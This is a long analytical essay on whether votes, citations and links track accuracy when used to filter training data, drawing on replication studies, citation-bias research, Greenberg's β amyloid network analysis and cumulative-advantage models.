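So far the filter has used popularity itself. A quality classifier such as DCLM's sees only a page's wording, and this changes both weights.

Luck barely affects what the classifier learns, because across 100,000 threads it helps dry answers about as often as chatty ones. The classifier does learn style, because the same phrases recur in thousands of popular answers. It learns to favour accurate answers only so far as their wording reveals that they are accurate.

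Suppose that accuracy and persuasiveness are unrelated, and that wording reveals half of the variance in persuasiveness but only a tenth of the variance in accuracy. Suppose also that the classifier learns to predict popularity from wording as well as anyone could. Its predictions then have a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{0.2^2\times 0.1+0.6^2\times 0.5}\approx 0.43.$$

The weight on accuracy becomes 0.2 × 0.1 / 0.43, or about 0.05, and the weight on persuasiveness becomes 0.6 × 0.5 / 0.43, or about 0.70. Keeping the top 10% now raises accuracy by 0.08 instead of 0.35, and persuasiveness by 1.23 instead of 1.05. Accuracy would start to fall at an $r$ of about −0.07 instead of −0.33. But if wording revealed half of the variance in both, the classifier would raise accuracy by 0.39 and persuasiveness by 1.18, both more than the raw votes do. So the second stage could make the bias much worse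 or improve accuracy, depending on how well wording reveals accuracy. Careful writing does show some signs of it, such as sources and exact figures.

Research on real classifiers gives some reason to expect that style will influence what a filter selects more than accuracy does. In *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025) note that an ideal classifier ranks a page by how much more likely it is to appear in the reference set of good examples than in the ordinary pool. The highest-scoring pages are therefore distinctive as well as typical of the reference set. For most of the reference sets they tried, including ELI5 combined with OpenHermes, making the filter stricter eventually made the trained models worse at predicting the reference set as a whole. So even if upvoted answers are unusually accurate on average, the pages a strict filter selects may not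 be. Nait Saada and colleagues conclude that the "quality" these classifiers capture is closely related to similarity of style or subject.

Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, tested style more directly. They had a language model rewrite 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia, instructing it to preserve the information. The average score from the FineWeb-Edu classifier rose from 1.19 to 1.49, and the effect was larger for two similar classifiers. Depending on the classifier, about 5% to 7% of the pages rose above the usual cut-off. The rewriting may have introduced some errors, and the classifiers were trained on a language model's ratings, not votes. Still, the result shows that a classifier can score a page higher because of its presentation when the content stays roughly the same.

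A style that accompanies accuracy in the training examples may not do so elsewhere. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes a similar problem in models that score chatbot answers. If informative answers tend to be both longer and better, the scoring model may learn to favour length, and selecting answers by its scores then produces longer answers that are no better. Similarly, people who understand yeast may explain it accurately and in a friendly way, but a filter that has learned to favour friendliness would raise the score of a friendly page about miracle cures just as much.

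To find out how a real classifier weighs the two qualities, researchers would need a random sample from the unfiltered pool, with fact-checkers' ratings of accuracy and separate ratings of persuasiveness. Comparing these with votes and classifier scores would show whether the second stage shrinks $a$ relative to $b$. Matched pages that share a style but differ in their facts would also help. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz ran the reverse test, changing the style and trying to keep the facts. If a classifier gives a true page and a false version of it nearly the same score, it can favour accuracy only through other features that tend to occur with accuracy.

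## Are highly cited findings more likely to be true?

Replication projects make it possible to test whether highly cited findings are more likely to be true. Researchers choose findings by a fixed rule and repeat the studies, and the results can then be compared with each original paper's citation count. Nobody has done the same for web pages by fact-checking a large random sample and comparing the results with votes.

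Serra-Garcia and Gneezy (2021), in *Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones*, made this comparison using three replication projects. One had repeated 100 experiments from leading psychology journals, another 18 from two top economics journals, and the third 21 social science experiments from *Nature* and *Science*. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy used all the economics and *Nature*/*Science* studies but only 41 from psychology, because they limited their main analysis to studies where experts had bet on whether the result would replicate. A paper counted as replicated if the repeat experiment found a statistically significant effect in the same direction as the original. Of the 80 papers, 40 replicated.

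Serra-Garcia and Gneezy collected each paper's Google Scholar citations up to the end of 2019. On average, papers that failed to replicate had 153 more citations than those that replicated, or about 16 more per year. That is a large gap, since papers in *Nature* and *Science* typically received about 40 citations a year at the time, and papers in the psychology journals between 3 and 6. The gap was widest for *Nature* and *Science*, at about 300 citations in total. But only eight of those papers had failed to replicate, and the gap did not differ significantly between the three replication projects.

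The figure of 153 is a difference in citations, though many readers have taken it as a ratio. UC San Diego's press release, *A New Replication Crisis*, announced that papers that fail to replicate are "cited 153 times more", and the article's own phrase, "cited 153 times less", is just as easy to misread. The yearly figures confirm that 153 is a difference, since a gap of 16 citations a year over about nine years comes to 144. *Does the Market of Citations Reward Reproducible Work?* (Raff, 2022) puts the average in these data at 438 citations per paper. If failed papers had 153 times as many citations as replicated ones, they would average about 870 and the replicated ones about 6, which is far too few for papers in such prominent journals. The actual gap is about a third of the average.

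The gap did not close after the failed replications appeared. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy gathered about 2,460 later citations of the failed papers and checked those they could read. Only 12% acknowledged the failure or mentioned mixed evidence. Papers that cited failed findings received about as many citations themselves as papers that cited replicated ones (25.6 and 23.7 on average).

### Do reviewers accept weaker evidence for interesting results?

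Serra-Garcia and Gneezy suggest that reviewers lower their standards when a result is interesting. An interesting paper could then be published on weak evidence and later attract citations because it is interesting. They point to the experts' bets, which paid out if a study replicated, so the market price of each bet estimated that study's chance of replicating. Papers with lower prices had more citations, which suggests that people in the field could recognise doubtful findings when they tried.

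They also say that they can't test this account because they have no data on rejected papers. *Citation counts and journal impact factors do not capture some indicators of research quality* (Dougherty and Horne, 2022) gives the account some support. It used ratings of how surprising each of the 100 psychology findings was. The more surprising findings replicated less often, although the evidence for this was inconclusive by one of the two statistical measures. Surprising findings also tended to appear in journals with slightly higher impact factors (roughly the average number of citations that a journal's recent papers receive).

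But surprising findings would fail more often even if reviewers held every paper to the same standard. Suppose two papers each present evidence that is nine times as likely to occur if the claim is true as if it is false. A claim that had a 50% chance of being true beforehand now has a 90% chance, while a surprising claim that started at 10% reaches only 50%. Dougherty and Horne estimated the strength of evidence in each paper, on a scale that treats all claims as equally plausible beforehand. Their estimates fell only from about 0.90 in the lowest-impact journals to 0.87 in the highest. That looks more like reviewers applying one standard to every paper than a much lower one to exciting results, though impact factor is only a rough guide to how exciting a paper is.

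The account also depends on reviewers being able to spot weak findings and act on them consistently. *Assessments of Credibility in the Social and Behavioral Sciences* (2026) compared predictions by people and machines with replication results, and the typical correlation was just 0.23. Dougherty and Horne describe an experiment at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, in which two panels reviewed the same submissions. The organisers estimated that 60% of decisions were arbitrary, compared with 78% if the panels had chosen at random. Reviewers may well favour interesting work, but probably too erratically to explain a large gap in citations.

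### The reanalysis

Raff reanalysed the same data and did not find that failed papers received more citations. He first examined Serra-Garcia and Gneezy's use of Poisson regression, a common way to analyse counts that assumes the variance equals the mean. If papers average 438 citations, this implies a standard deviation of about 21. In the data it is about 710, because a few papers are extremely famous. Assuming so little spread can easily make the effect of a few famous papers look like a general pattern.

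This objection is weaker than it sounds, because the main regressions used robust standard errors, which allow for extra spread. But 80 papers is still a small sample when citations vary so much. With a standard deviation of 710, two groups of 40 papers could easily differ by 160 citations by chance. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy reduced this noise by comparing papers within each project, but some of it must remain.

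Raff also used a different sample. He found 139 records in the data and could not work out how the original analysis had arrived at 80. The numbers match if the original analysis left out the 59 psychology studies without a betting market, since the data would then cover 100 psychology studies and 39 others. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy report that the gap is small and not significant across the whole psychology project, but that adding the other psychology studies leaves their combined result much the same. If so, that result depends heavily on the 39 papers from economics, *Nature* and *Science*, of which 15 failed to replicate.

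Raff then ran six simple regressions, varying the method, the source of the citation counts, and whether to include replications from medicine. Papers that failed to replicate did not have more citations in any of them. He found no significant relationship using counts from Google Scholar, but papers that replicated had significantly more citations when he used counts from Semantic Scholar, another index. The two indexes agree closely, so the different results suggest a problem with the regressions, which Raff attributes to mixing papers from different fields.

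Suppose, for illustration, that every *Nature* or *Science* paper has 1,000 citations and every psychology paper has 200, whether or not it replicates. In the replication projects, 13 of the 21 *Nature* and *Science* papers replicated, as did 39 of the 100 psychology papers. In the combined data, replicated papers would average 400 citations and failed ones 293, even though replicated and failed papers have the same number of citations within each group. Mixing fields can therefore make it look as if papers that replicate are cited more when they aren't. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy adjusted for the project each paper came from, so this flaw is a better explanation for Raff's unstable regressions than for Serra-Garcia and Gneezy's negative result.

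His main analysis keeps the fields apart and follows each paper's citations year by year for up to ten years. In simplified form, it is

$$\log \mu_i = b_f + \beta_f R_i, \qquad \mu_{i,t}=\mu_i\, g^{\max(t-s,\,0)}.$$

Here $R_i$ is 1 if paper $i$ replicated and 0 if it failed. $b_f$ sets the usual citation rate in field $f$, and $\beta_f$ is the link between replication and citations in that field, with a positive value meaning that replicated papers receive more citations. The second equation lets the yearly citation rate grow or shrink by a factor of $g$ each year after a delay of $s$ years. For example, if failed papers in a field start at 20 citations a year and $\beta_f$ is 0.1, a replicated paper starts at about 22. If $g$ is 1.1 and $s$ is 2, it reaches about 29 a year by year five.

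The actual counts vary around $\mu_{i,t}$ according to a negative binomial distribution, whose variance can be much larger than its mean. The model is hierarchical. It treats the $\beta_f$ of different fields as related, so the estimate for a field with few papers also uses data from the other fields. The model is also Bayesian, so it gives a range of plausible values for each $\beta_f$.

Raff found no relationship between replication and citations in psychology, economics, or the social science papers from *Nature* and *Science*, whichever index he used. In medicine, papers that replicated received more citations. His model explained between 19% and 41% of the variation in citations, while the best of the three simple regressions that allowed for extra spread explained 0.4%. But with only 18 papers from economics and 21 from *Nature* and *Science*, the reanalysis could miss even a fairly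 large gap. The model also borrows information between fields, which pulls unusual results towards the average. The reanalysis gives good reason to doubt that papers that failed to replicate receive more citations, but it doesn't show that the true gap in these fields is zero.

Replicated papers also received more citations in machine learning. Raff analysed this field separately because he had chosen many of the papers out of personal interest. He had tried to reproduce them himself, so a failure may mean only that a paper was hard to follow. Machine learning papers with public code also received more citations in his data. *Position* (2026) reports that, at five major conferences from 2021 to 2025, papers with official public code averaged more than twice as many citations as papers without. Researchers can build on a method more easily if they can get it to run, so they may cite these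 papers more for their usefulness than for their truth. Still, useful papers are probably also more accurate here, because few people can build on a method that doesn't work.

### Errors and weak evidence

Dougherty and Horne compared citation counts with other signs of reliability in a far larger sample: 667,208 statistical tests from 45,144 articles in psychology and neuroscience. They used results from statcheck, a program that recalculates each reported p-value from the other numbers printed with it. The p-value is the probability of getting data at least as extreme as those observed if there were no real effect, and researchers usually call a result significant when its p-value is below 0.05.

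About one article in eight contained an error that changed whether a result was significant. Most of these errors favoured the authors. In 8,515 cases they reported a result as significant when it wasn't, and in 1,589 cases they made the opposite mistake. Articles with at least one such error had slightly more citations on average (52.1 against 46.8), but this relationship disappeared when Dougherty and Horne accounted for the number of tests, the subfield, the year and other differences. The number of tests matters because longer articles have more tests, and so more chances for error. Across nearly 300,000 significant tests, citations were also almost unrelated to the strength of the evidence.

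Checking the printed numbers catches only some errors. *What We Learned from Trying to Reproduce Psychological Science* (Brodeur, Abdul Baki and Fazio, 2026) describes how 67 teams tried to reproduce the results of 64 recent articles in one leading journal. Starting from the authors' final datasets, the teams fully reproduced 58% of the articles and partly reproduced another 33%. Starting from the raw data, they fully reproduced only 28%. An article can therefore pass a check like statcheck even if nobody can reconstruct how its authors got from their raw data to their numbers.

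Dougherty and Horne combined 190 replication attempts from eight sources, mainly in psychology, of which 80 succeeded. The attempts include the 100 psychology experiments behind the studies above, so this is not an entirely separate test. After adjusting only for subfield and year, the estimated link between citations and replication was slightly positive but well within the range of chance. A typical paper had a 42% chance of replicating, and a paper with ten times as many citations would have a chance of about 46%. The 95% interval for the latter estimate runs from 34% to 58%, so the data are compatible with a modest effect in either direction. If papers are also compared at the same impact factor and number of authors, the estimate for the more cited paper rises to 56%, with an interval from 42% to 69%.

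Experts' judgments are also only loosely related to citations. *A memory-theoretic account of citation propagation* describes a study in which chemists picked the most significant articles from an issue of a leading journal. The correlation between their choices and the articles' citations 13 years later was 0.19.

### Are prestigious journals more reliable?

Impact factor is a popularity signal for a whole journal, much as harmonic centrality is for a whole website. A dataset builder who favoured famous journals would be filtering by popularity even without checking any paper's citations.

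Articles in high-impact journals contain fewer reporting errors. Dougherty and Horne estimate that errors that change a result's statistical significance fall from about 4 per 100 tests in the lowest-impact journals to just under 2 in the highest, with nearly all of the drop at the low end of the range. Better copy-editing might explain this. But papers in higher-impact journals also appear less likely to replicate. Their estimate implies that if a paper has a 50% chance of replicating, a paper in a journal with 2.7 times the impact factor has a chance of about 31%. The interval for this estimate excludes zero effect, but by another statistical measure the evidence is too weak to decide between a negative link and none.

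*Deep Impact* (Brembs, Button and Munafò, 2013), an older review, gathered similar evidence from other fields. Studies linking genes to psychiatric traits overestimated the effects more when they appeared in higher-impact journals. In crystallography, the protein structures in high-ranking journals were of lower quality. But across 650 neuroscience studies, impact factor was unrelated to statistical power, the chance that a study will detect an effect if there is one. In two sets of surgery journals, those with higher impact factors published stronger kinds of evidence. Dougherty and Horne cite later studies in social psychology and cognitive neuroscience that found correlations of about −0.42 between impact factor and power. Overall, the evidence suggests that prestigious journals are no more reliable than others and may be somewhat less so, at least in fields that reward surprising results.

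Journals' retraction rates seem to give the clearest result but are the hardest to interpret. Brembs and colleagues report that differences in impact factor account for 77% of the variation in retraction rates between journals. More people read papers in famous journals, so errors there are more likely to be found. Brembs and colleagues accept that this explains part of the pattern but doubt that it explains all of it.

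### Do citations fall when a finding fails?

Researchers cite a finding only slightly less after others fail to replicate it, so time does little to bring popularity into line with truth. *Is Psychological Science Self-Correcting?* followed 98 psychology articles from 2008 whose replications appeared in 2015. Compared with successful replications, failed ones reduced citations by 5% to 9%, which was not statistically significant. Fewer than 3% of the articles that cited an original study also cited its replication. *Failing to replicate predicts citation declines in psychology* (2023) followed 228 papers that failed to replicate for longer, and estimates an average fall of 14%, which grew over time. The larger study is probably the better guide, since the first had only a few years to detect a slow decline.

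Even a 14% fall in new citations makes little difference to a paper's total. Suppose a paper receives 30 citations a year for five years and then fails to replicate. If it receives 14% fewer citations over the next five years, it ends with 279 instead of 300. A filter based on citation counts would treat the two totals as nearly equal.

Published criticism seems to affect citations even less. *The origin, consequence, and visibility of criticism in science* (2024) compared papers criticised in letters to *Nature*, *Science* and some physics journals with similar papers that had drawn no such letters, and found little difference in how their citations grew over the next three years. Many authors may not know about a criticism or a failed replication. De Ruiter (2023) says in *Automatically Finding and Categorizing Replication Studies* that papers keep being cited after failing to replicate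 because replications are hard to find. He trained software to tell failed replications from successful ones, but it did only moderately better than chance.

Retraction has a much larger effect. Researchers who compared retracted biomedical papers with similar papers found that retraction cut yearly citations by about two-thirds. A retraction notice comes from the journal and marks the original paper as withdrawn, whereas a failed replication is a separate article that readers may never see. So authors do cite a paper less when its problems are hard to miss. But some still cite retracted papers, and retraction can take years. *The Lancet* took 12 years to retract Andrew Wakefield's 1998 paper linking vaccination to autism. Retractions are also rare. Brembs and colleagues put the rate at about 0.02% of articles in the early 2010s, far below the share of findings that fail to replicate.

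### How well does replication measure truth?

A replication can miss a real effect, or seem to confirm a false one by repeating the original study's flaw. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* applied 13 measures of replication success to results for 164 papers from six disciplines. Between 29% and 75% of the papers passed, depending on the measure. López-Nicolás (2026), in *Evaluation of replication success*, simulated studies like these and found that one original study and one replication often provide too little information for a firm conclusion.

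If such errors are random, they make any link between citations and truth, positive or negative, look weaker than it is. Suppose that highly cited findings are true 20 percentage points less often than others, and that replications give the wrong answer one time in five for both true and false claims. The replication rates of the two groups would then differ by only 12 points.

Sample size also affects replication. *How Replicable Are Statistically Significant Findings?* (2026) reports that results from observational studies replicate better than results from randomised trials because their samples are larger. This holds even though observational studies show more signs of p-hacking, which means trying different analyses until one gives a significant result. A small but careful experiment can fail to replicate because its result was statistically fragile, even when the claim is true.

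The replicated papers aren't a random sample of research either. In the 164-paper project, researchers chose 1,500 eligible papers by stratified random sampling, but volunteers started on only 198 of them, partly because some studies were cheaper or easier to repeat. Psychology's share rose from 25% of the eligible papers to 35% of the completed ones. The project also excluded claims that an effect was absent. The three projects that Serra-Garcia and Gneezy used covered only leading journals, so they can't show whether citations separate good research from bad across the whole literature. Citation counts might do better there, because they could help exclude very poor work that a leading journal would have rejected.

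*Assessments of Credibility in the Social and Behavioral Sciences* used data from the same programme as the 164-paper project to look for characteristics that distinguish papers that replicate, which the project itself did not do. The typical correlation between measures of repeatability and other possible signs of credibility was just 0.08, so the weak results for citations are not unusual.

### The link in each field

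The best estimate of the link between citations and replication depends on the field.

| Field | Link with replication | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Psychology | Near zero | Dougherty and Horne; Raff |
| Economics and social science in *Nature* and *Science* | Zero or negative | Serra-Garcia and Gneezy; Raff |
| Medicine | Positive | Raff |
| Machine learning | Positive | Raff |

The psychology estimate is the most secure because it comes from the most replications. The evidence for a negative link in economics and general social science comes from only 39 papers, and Raff found no link when he analysed the same papers. Cancer biology offers some support for the positive result in medicine. *Enriching meta-analyses through scoping review, bibliometrics, and alternative impact metrics* (2023) found that fully replicated cancer studies had more online attention, and more citations in patents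 and policy documents, than studies that replicated partly or not at all. Researchers who want to develop a drug from a finding have to make it work, which may explain why reliable results attract more citations in medicine than in psychology.

In the earlier model, a popularity filter's effect on accuracy depends on the total link between popularity and accuracy, $a+br$. For published psychology papers, that total appears to be close to zero, so choosing the most cited papers would do little for accuracy. Even if the chosen papers had ten times as many citations as the rest, the central estimate is that 46% would replicate instead of 42%. In medicine and machine learning, the same filter would probably improve accuracy, though the data are too thin to estimate by how much. It might reduce accuracy in economics, but the evidence for that is weaker than the fame of the 153-citation gap suggests.

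## Do authors cite to support a claim or to persuade?

In psychology, a paper's citation count is almost unrelated to whether its result replicates. One possible reason is that authors cite for purposes that have little to do with truth. Sociologists of science have two main theories of why authors cite, and a citation count measures something different under each.

The normative theory of citation comes from Robert Merton, the sociologist who described the Matthew effect. Scientists give their findings away by publishing them, and colleagues give them recognition in return. A citation provides some of that recognition and also directs readers to the source so that they can check it. Merton thought that training and peer review kept most authors to the rule of acknowledging whatever work they had used, whoever wrote it. If so, a paper's citation count should roughly follow its contribution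 to later research. The count still would not measure truth, since a paper that turns out to be wrong can contribute to later research.

According to the constructivist theory, authors cite to persuade readers. Nigel Gilbert argued in his 1977 essay "Referencing as Persuasion" that authors prefer to cite papers their readers already consider important and correct, and may cite respected work for its authority even when it has little bearing on their own. Latour adds in *Science in Action* that authors change the standing of the papers they cite. In one of his examples, Andrew Schally published the structure of a hormone that triggers the release of growth hormone. Veber and colleagues pointed out that the structure resembled part of haemoglobin, which suggested that Schally had analysed a contaminant. Schally cited their paper but wrote that the significance of the resemblance "remains to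 be established".

It didn't work, and later authors cited the resemblance as settled and Schally's discovery as a blunder. Latour takes this to show that a statement becomes a fact only when later papers repeat it without qualification. But other researchers had tested Schally's substance with a different method and failed to get his result, so the example also suggests that evidence limits what clever citing can achieve.

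### What citing authors report

Authors do cite to persuade, but that alone doesn't make their citing dishonest. White (2009), in *Letter to the Editors*, separates ordinary persuasion, such as citing a good study to support an argument, from "dark persuasion", which includes misrepresenting sources and citing big names for their prestige. Terrence Brooks asked 26 researchers at the University of Iowa why they included each of 900 references, and giving credit came last among seven motives. White thinks the respondents took "persuasiveness" to mean building a case, which honest authors also do.

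White also argues that even if dark persuasion were common, the citation data would look the same as if authors were acknowledging work that had influenced them. Some studies have tried to tell the two apart anyway. *Normative versus social constructivist processes in the allocation of citations* (Baldi, 1998) modelled which papers on celestial masers, a topic in astrophysics, cited which others. A paper's content and quality predicted its citations, while its author's rank did not. But D'Ippoliti (2018) found that social ties and ideological closeness, along with shared topics and methods, helped predict which Italian academic economists cited each other. The findings may differ because astronomers have fewer ideological positions to share.

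*How status of research papers affects the way they are read and cited* (Teplitskiy, Duede and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 9,380 authors in 15 fields about 17,154 of their references. Respondents said that about 54% of the references had at most a minor influence on their research, such as adding a sentence to the discussion. This fits poorly with the idea that authors mainly cite work that greatly influenced them. It doesn't show that they cited these papers misleadingly, though, because a paper can support a claim without having much influence on the research.

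The survey found that references to highly cited papers were more likely to have had a major influence. The estimated chance was 6% for a paper with one citation, 16% for a paper with 1,000 and 21% for a paper with 10,000. If authors cited famous papers mostly for their names, those citations should instead be the most superficial.

Teplitskiy and colleagues also ran an experiment. They showed a random 15% of respondents how often others had cited each paper and how it ranked in its field, then asked all respondents to rate the papers as percentiles of the field. For papers in the less-cited half, seeing this information lowered ratings of overall quality by about 3 points and of generalizability by about 5. Ratings of validity, the closest of the five measures to accuracy, fell by about 2 points, which was not statistically significant. Seeing the information made no substantial difference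 for the more-cited half. The effect on a new reader may be larger, since the respondents had already cited these papers and some probably knew the counts.

Among people who had not seen the citation counts, validity also had the weakest connection with citations. They rated papers in the more-cited half about 3 points higher on validity, while individual ratings typically varied by 18 points. These ratings are opinions rather than replications, but they suggest that researchers don't see more-cited papers as much more likely to be right.

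### How one hypothesis became a fact

Checking whether authors cite a claim fairly requires reading what each of them wrote about it. Greenberg (2009) did this in *How citation distortions create unfounded authority* for a claim about inclusion body myositis, a muscle disease. The claim is that patients' muscle fibres produce β amyloid, a protein known from Alzheimer's disease, and that this protein damages the fibres.

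Greenberg, a neurologist, searched the medical literature up to October 2007 and found 242 papers that discussed the claim. He extracted every statement about the claim and the 675 citations attached to those statements. He then built a network in which each paper is a point and each citation is an arrow, and classed each citation as supportive, neutral or critical. A colleague checked 17% of the papers, including all those with primary data (experiments that looked for the molecules in patients' muscle).

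Four heavily cited papers, all from one laboratory, reported finding the molecules there. Six others contained data that weakened or contradicted the claim. Three of these came from independent laboratories and covered 35 patients, of whom 28 had no affected fibres and seven had five or fewer, whereas a typical biopsy contains thousands of fibres. Two more came from the same laboratory as the supportive papers and reported that some of the molecules also appeared in other muscle diseases.

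Of the 214 citations to these ten papers, 94% went to the four supportive ones. That is about 50 citations for each supportive paper and two for each critical one. The laboratory that produced evidence on both sides mostly cited its supportive results. No later paper refuted the critical data.

Review articles then amplified the claim. Greenberg measured this by counting citation paths, which are chains of one or more citations linking one paper to another. Supportive citations grew sevenfold between 1996 and 2007, to 636, while supportive paths grew 777-fold, to 220,553. The critical side ended with 21 citations and 28 paths. The path counts exaggerate the difference because one citation can add many paths. If a review cites four data papers and ten later papers cite the review, those 14 citations create 54 paths. But the counts do show how concentrated the literature was, since four reviews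 by one research group, none with new data on the claim, lay on 95% of all paths.

Some statements also became more certain as authors repeated them. One early paper suggested that certain β amyloid deposits "may represent early changes" of the disease. A later paper cited it but dropped the "may", stating that the deposits precede the other damage. In all, 27 papers made some version of this claim about timing, and nine of the 37 citations supporting it were to papers that did not discuss timing. Three papers also cited a study as confirmation even though it had found no β amyloid in three of five patients and only a few affected fibres in the other two.

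Greenberg found the same habits in funding applications. He obtained nine successful proposals to the US National Institutes of Health, and eight of them contained biased citing or invented facts. One proposal justified its focus on β amyloid with the protein's supposed early appearance.

Greenberg did not test whether the claim is true, and he studied only one claim, which may be an unusually bad case. In his simulation of fair citing, he added critical citations wherever an author had made a supportive statement, and five of the six neglected papers became authorities in the network. This result is less informative than it seems, because adding so many citations to so few papers was almost bound to have that effect. The neglect of published data is much better evidence, because anyone can check it by reading the papers.

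### Why nobody need have lied

Some of the misstatements look careless or worse, but Greenberg points out that many authors may not have known about the critical data, which no review article mentioned. An author who trusted the reviews and cited the same papers would have passed on the bias without sharing it. Negative results also spread poorly for the innocent reason that their authors often have nothing more to say about them.

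He suggests that the field may have been in an information cascade, in which people sensibly follow the prevailing view rather than their own evidence. Suppose a claim is false, and each author has private evidence that is right 70% of the time. Authors publish their conclusions in turn and give each earlier conclusion the same weight as their own evidence. In a tie, they trust their own evidence. If the first two endorse the claim, the third should endorse it even with evidence against it, because two outweigh one. Every later author is in the same position, and their private evidence is never published.

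The first two authors are both wrong 9% of the time (0.3 × 0.3) and both right 49% of the time. Otherwise they disagree, and the next pair starts afresh. The chance that the field settles on the false claim is therefore

$$\frac{0.09}{0.09+0.49}\approx 0.16.$$

All these authors are honest, and if a hundred of them had pooled their evidence, they would almost certainly have been right. The β amyloid case fits this only partly, because the contrary evidence was in print. Researchers also had selfish reasons to agree. Greenberg notes that funders wanted strong hypotheses based on the current literature, and that repeating an accepted claim made it easier to publish.

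### Coerced, traded and bought citations

Other distortions are deliberate. In coercive citation, an editor tells authors to add references to the editor's own journal without naming a relevant paper or a gap in the manuscript. Allen Wilhite and Eric Fong surveyed thousands of researchers in economics, business, psychology and sociology for a 2012 article in *Science*, and about one in five reported that this had happened to them. Journals can also agree to cite one another. In 2013 Thomson Reuters, which then published impact factors, suspended those of four Brazilian medical journals that had cited one another in bulk. Some citations are sold. In 2024, researchers at New York University Abu Dhabi described posing as a fictional scientist and buying 50 Google Scholar citations for $300.

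These practices inflate the citation counts of particular journals and people. An editor who wants a higher impact factor has no reason to care whether the extra references go to true or false papers, so coercion mostly adds noise. Bought citations may do more harm if researchers with weak work are the most likely to buy them.

### What carries over to votes and links

People who manipulate votes usually want attention for a particular page, such as an advertisement or a political story, so bought votes are more likely than coerced citations to favour particular claims regardless of their support. WebText's threshold was so low that two extra accounts would have been enough to get a page in, because Reddit counts the poster's own vote as the first point. Few people could have known at the time that votes would select training data, but anyone who wants to influence a model now has a reason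 to manipulate them. A classifier such as DCLM's would be much harder to influence, because a campaign would have to shift the votes in thousands of ELI5 threads in the same direction.

Search optimisation, the practice of designing pages and links to rank well in search engines, is the web's closest equivalent to a citation ring. How well it works depends on how popularity is measured. Suppose someone sets up 1,000 new hosts that link only to one target, and a crawler finds them all. Under the simple PageRank formula with $\alpha=0.85$, each new host has a rank of at least $0.15/N$ and passes on 85% of it, so together they give the target at least 127 times the rank of an average host. Harmonic centrality, which Common Crawl uses, is harder to inflate this way. On a web of 100 million hosts, a host four links away from most others scores about 25 million, and 1,000 fake hosts add only 1,000.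 A single link from that well-connected host would put the target five links from most of the web and give it a score of about 20 million, so it would do more to get the target crawled than the 1,000 fake hosts would.

A citation shows who made it and when, in a sentence that anyone can compare with the source. Greenberg's study depended on this information. A link gives outsiders less to check, since the linking page and its words are public but its owner may not be. A vote gives them almost nothing. Reddit can look for suspicious accounts, but a corpus builder with only the final score can't tell whether voters checked the answer, liked the joke or were paid. Votes could therefore have the kind of bias Greenberg found, and outsiders would have no comparable way to trace it.

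### When persuasive citing biases a filter

Persuasive citing changes a citation filter's selection only if it benefits some papers more than others. Suppose two papers have earned 200 and 100 citations through real influence, and persuasive citing doubles both counts. The first still has twice as many as the second. To make the filter less accurate, persuasive citing has to favour certain claims regardless of how well supported they are.

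Researchers have found citation bias most clearly for positive results. In *Scientific Citations Favor Positive Results*, Duyx, Urlings and colleagues (2017) reviewed 52 studies of citation bias, of which 29 found bias, 12 had mixed results and 11 found none. In their meta-analysis, articles whose authors explicitly concluded that their hypothesis was supported were cited 2.7 times as often as others (95% interval 2.0 to 3.7). Some of that gap may reflect differences in quality.

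Suppose that eight of ten studies support a true claim and two of another ten support a false one. If each supportive study gets 2.7 times as many citations as an unsupportive one, the share of citations going to supportive studies is 92% for the true claim and 40% for the false one. Weighting studies by citations therefore doubles the false claim's apparent support from 20%, but raises the true claim's by only 12 percentage points. The true claim still has more support, but the gap shrinks from 60 to 52 points.

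The bias doesn't always run this way. The James Lind Library's *Citation bias* describes a study of pneumococcal vaccine reviews, which were twice as likely to cite trials that did not support the vaccine as trials that did. Most of the unsupportive trials were newer, so the reviewers may just have preferred recent work. In *Meta-assessment of bias in science*, Fanelli, Costas and Ioannidis examined a large random sample of meta-analyses from all disciplines and found that biases were fairly small overall, but that highly cited studies consistently tended to overestimate effects. Favouring those studies would probably produce a corpus that somewhat overstates both the evidence that effects are real and their size, even in fields where nobody manipulates citations.

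In the β amyloid literature, a filter that kept only the most cited papers would probably discard nearly all the critical data. Even without the filter, a model's training data would contain the claim far more often than the evidence against it, because supportive citations outnumbered critical ones by about 30 to 1 across the whole literature. A builder could reduce this imbalance by giving more weight to papers with primary data, where support and criticism were much closer in number.

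A classifier that judges text only by its wording could also favour claims that have lost their caveats. The careful and the overconfident statements about the timing of β amyloid differ largely in the word "may". If Reddit users prefer confident answers, a classifier trained on those answers could learn to score cautious phrasing lower. But it might instead learn to score cautious phrasing higher, because the ordinary web pages it learns to tell apart from those answers include plenty of advertising, which is seldom cautious.

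## How much of popularity is early luck and status?

A paper or post can attract attention simply because it or its author already has some. *The Matthew Effect in Science* (Merton, 1968) draws on sociologist Harriet Zuckerman's interviews with Nobel laureates, who repeatedly told her that famous scientists get too much credit, and unknown ones too little, for comparable work. Merton named the pattern after a verse in the Gospel of Matthew, in which those who have much receive more and those who have little lose even that.

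Merton found the Matthew effect mainly in two situations. When scientists of unequal fame write a paper together, readers tend to credit the famous one. When two scientists make the same discovery independently, the better-known one usually gets the recognition. Early in his career, one physicist watched famous colleagues get credit for things he had also worked out, and later he suspected that he was getting credit for other people's ideas. Merton trusted the laureates partly because they had gained from the effect and had no reason to complain, but their stories can't show how large it is.

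Derek de Solla Price gave the idea a mathematical form in 1976. Under his principle of cumulative advantage, a paper's chance of being cited again grows with the number of citations it already has. A few early citations can be enough to start this process, even for papers by unknown authors.

### Two equally good posts

In the simplest example, two equally good posts start with one vote each. Each new vote goes to one of them at random, with probability proportional to the votes it already has. Whichever post gets the first new vote then has two of the three votes, so it has a 2/3 chance of getting the next one.

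After two new votes, the chance that the first post has received both is 1/2 × 2/3, or 1/3. The chance that the second post has received both is also 1/3, which leaves 1/3 for an even split. The same pattern holds for any number of votes. After $n$ new votes, the chance that the first post has received exactly $k$ of them is

$$\binom{n}{k}\,\frac{k!\,(n-k)!}{(n+1)!}=\frac{1}{n+1}.$$

The fraction on the left is the chance of any one order of votes in which the first post gets $k$ votes, and the binomial coefficient counts those orders. The result doesn't depend on $k$, so every split is equally likely. As votes accumulate, each post's share settles at a value that is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1.

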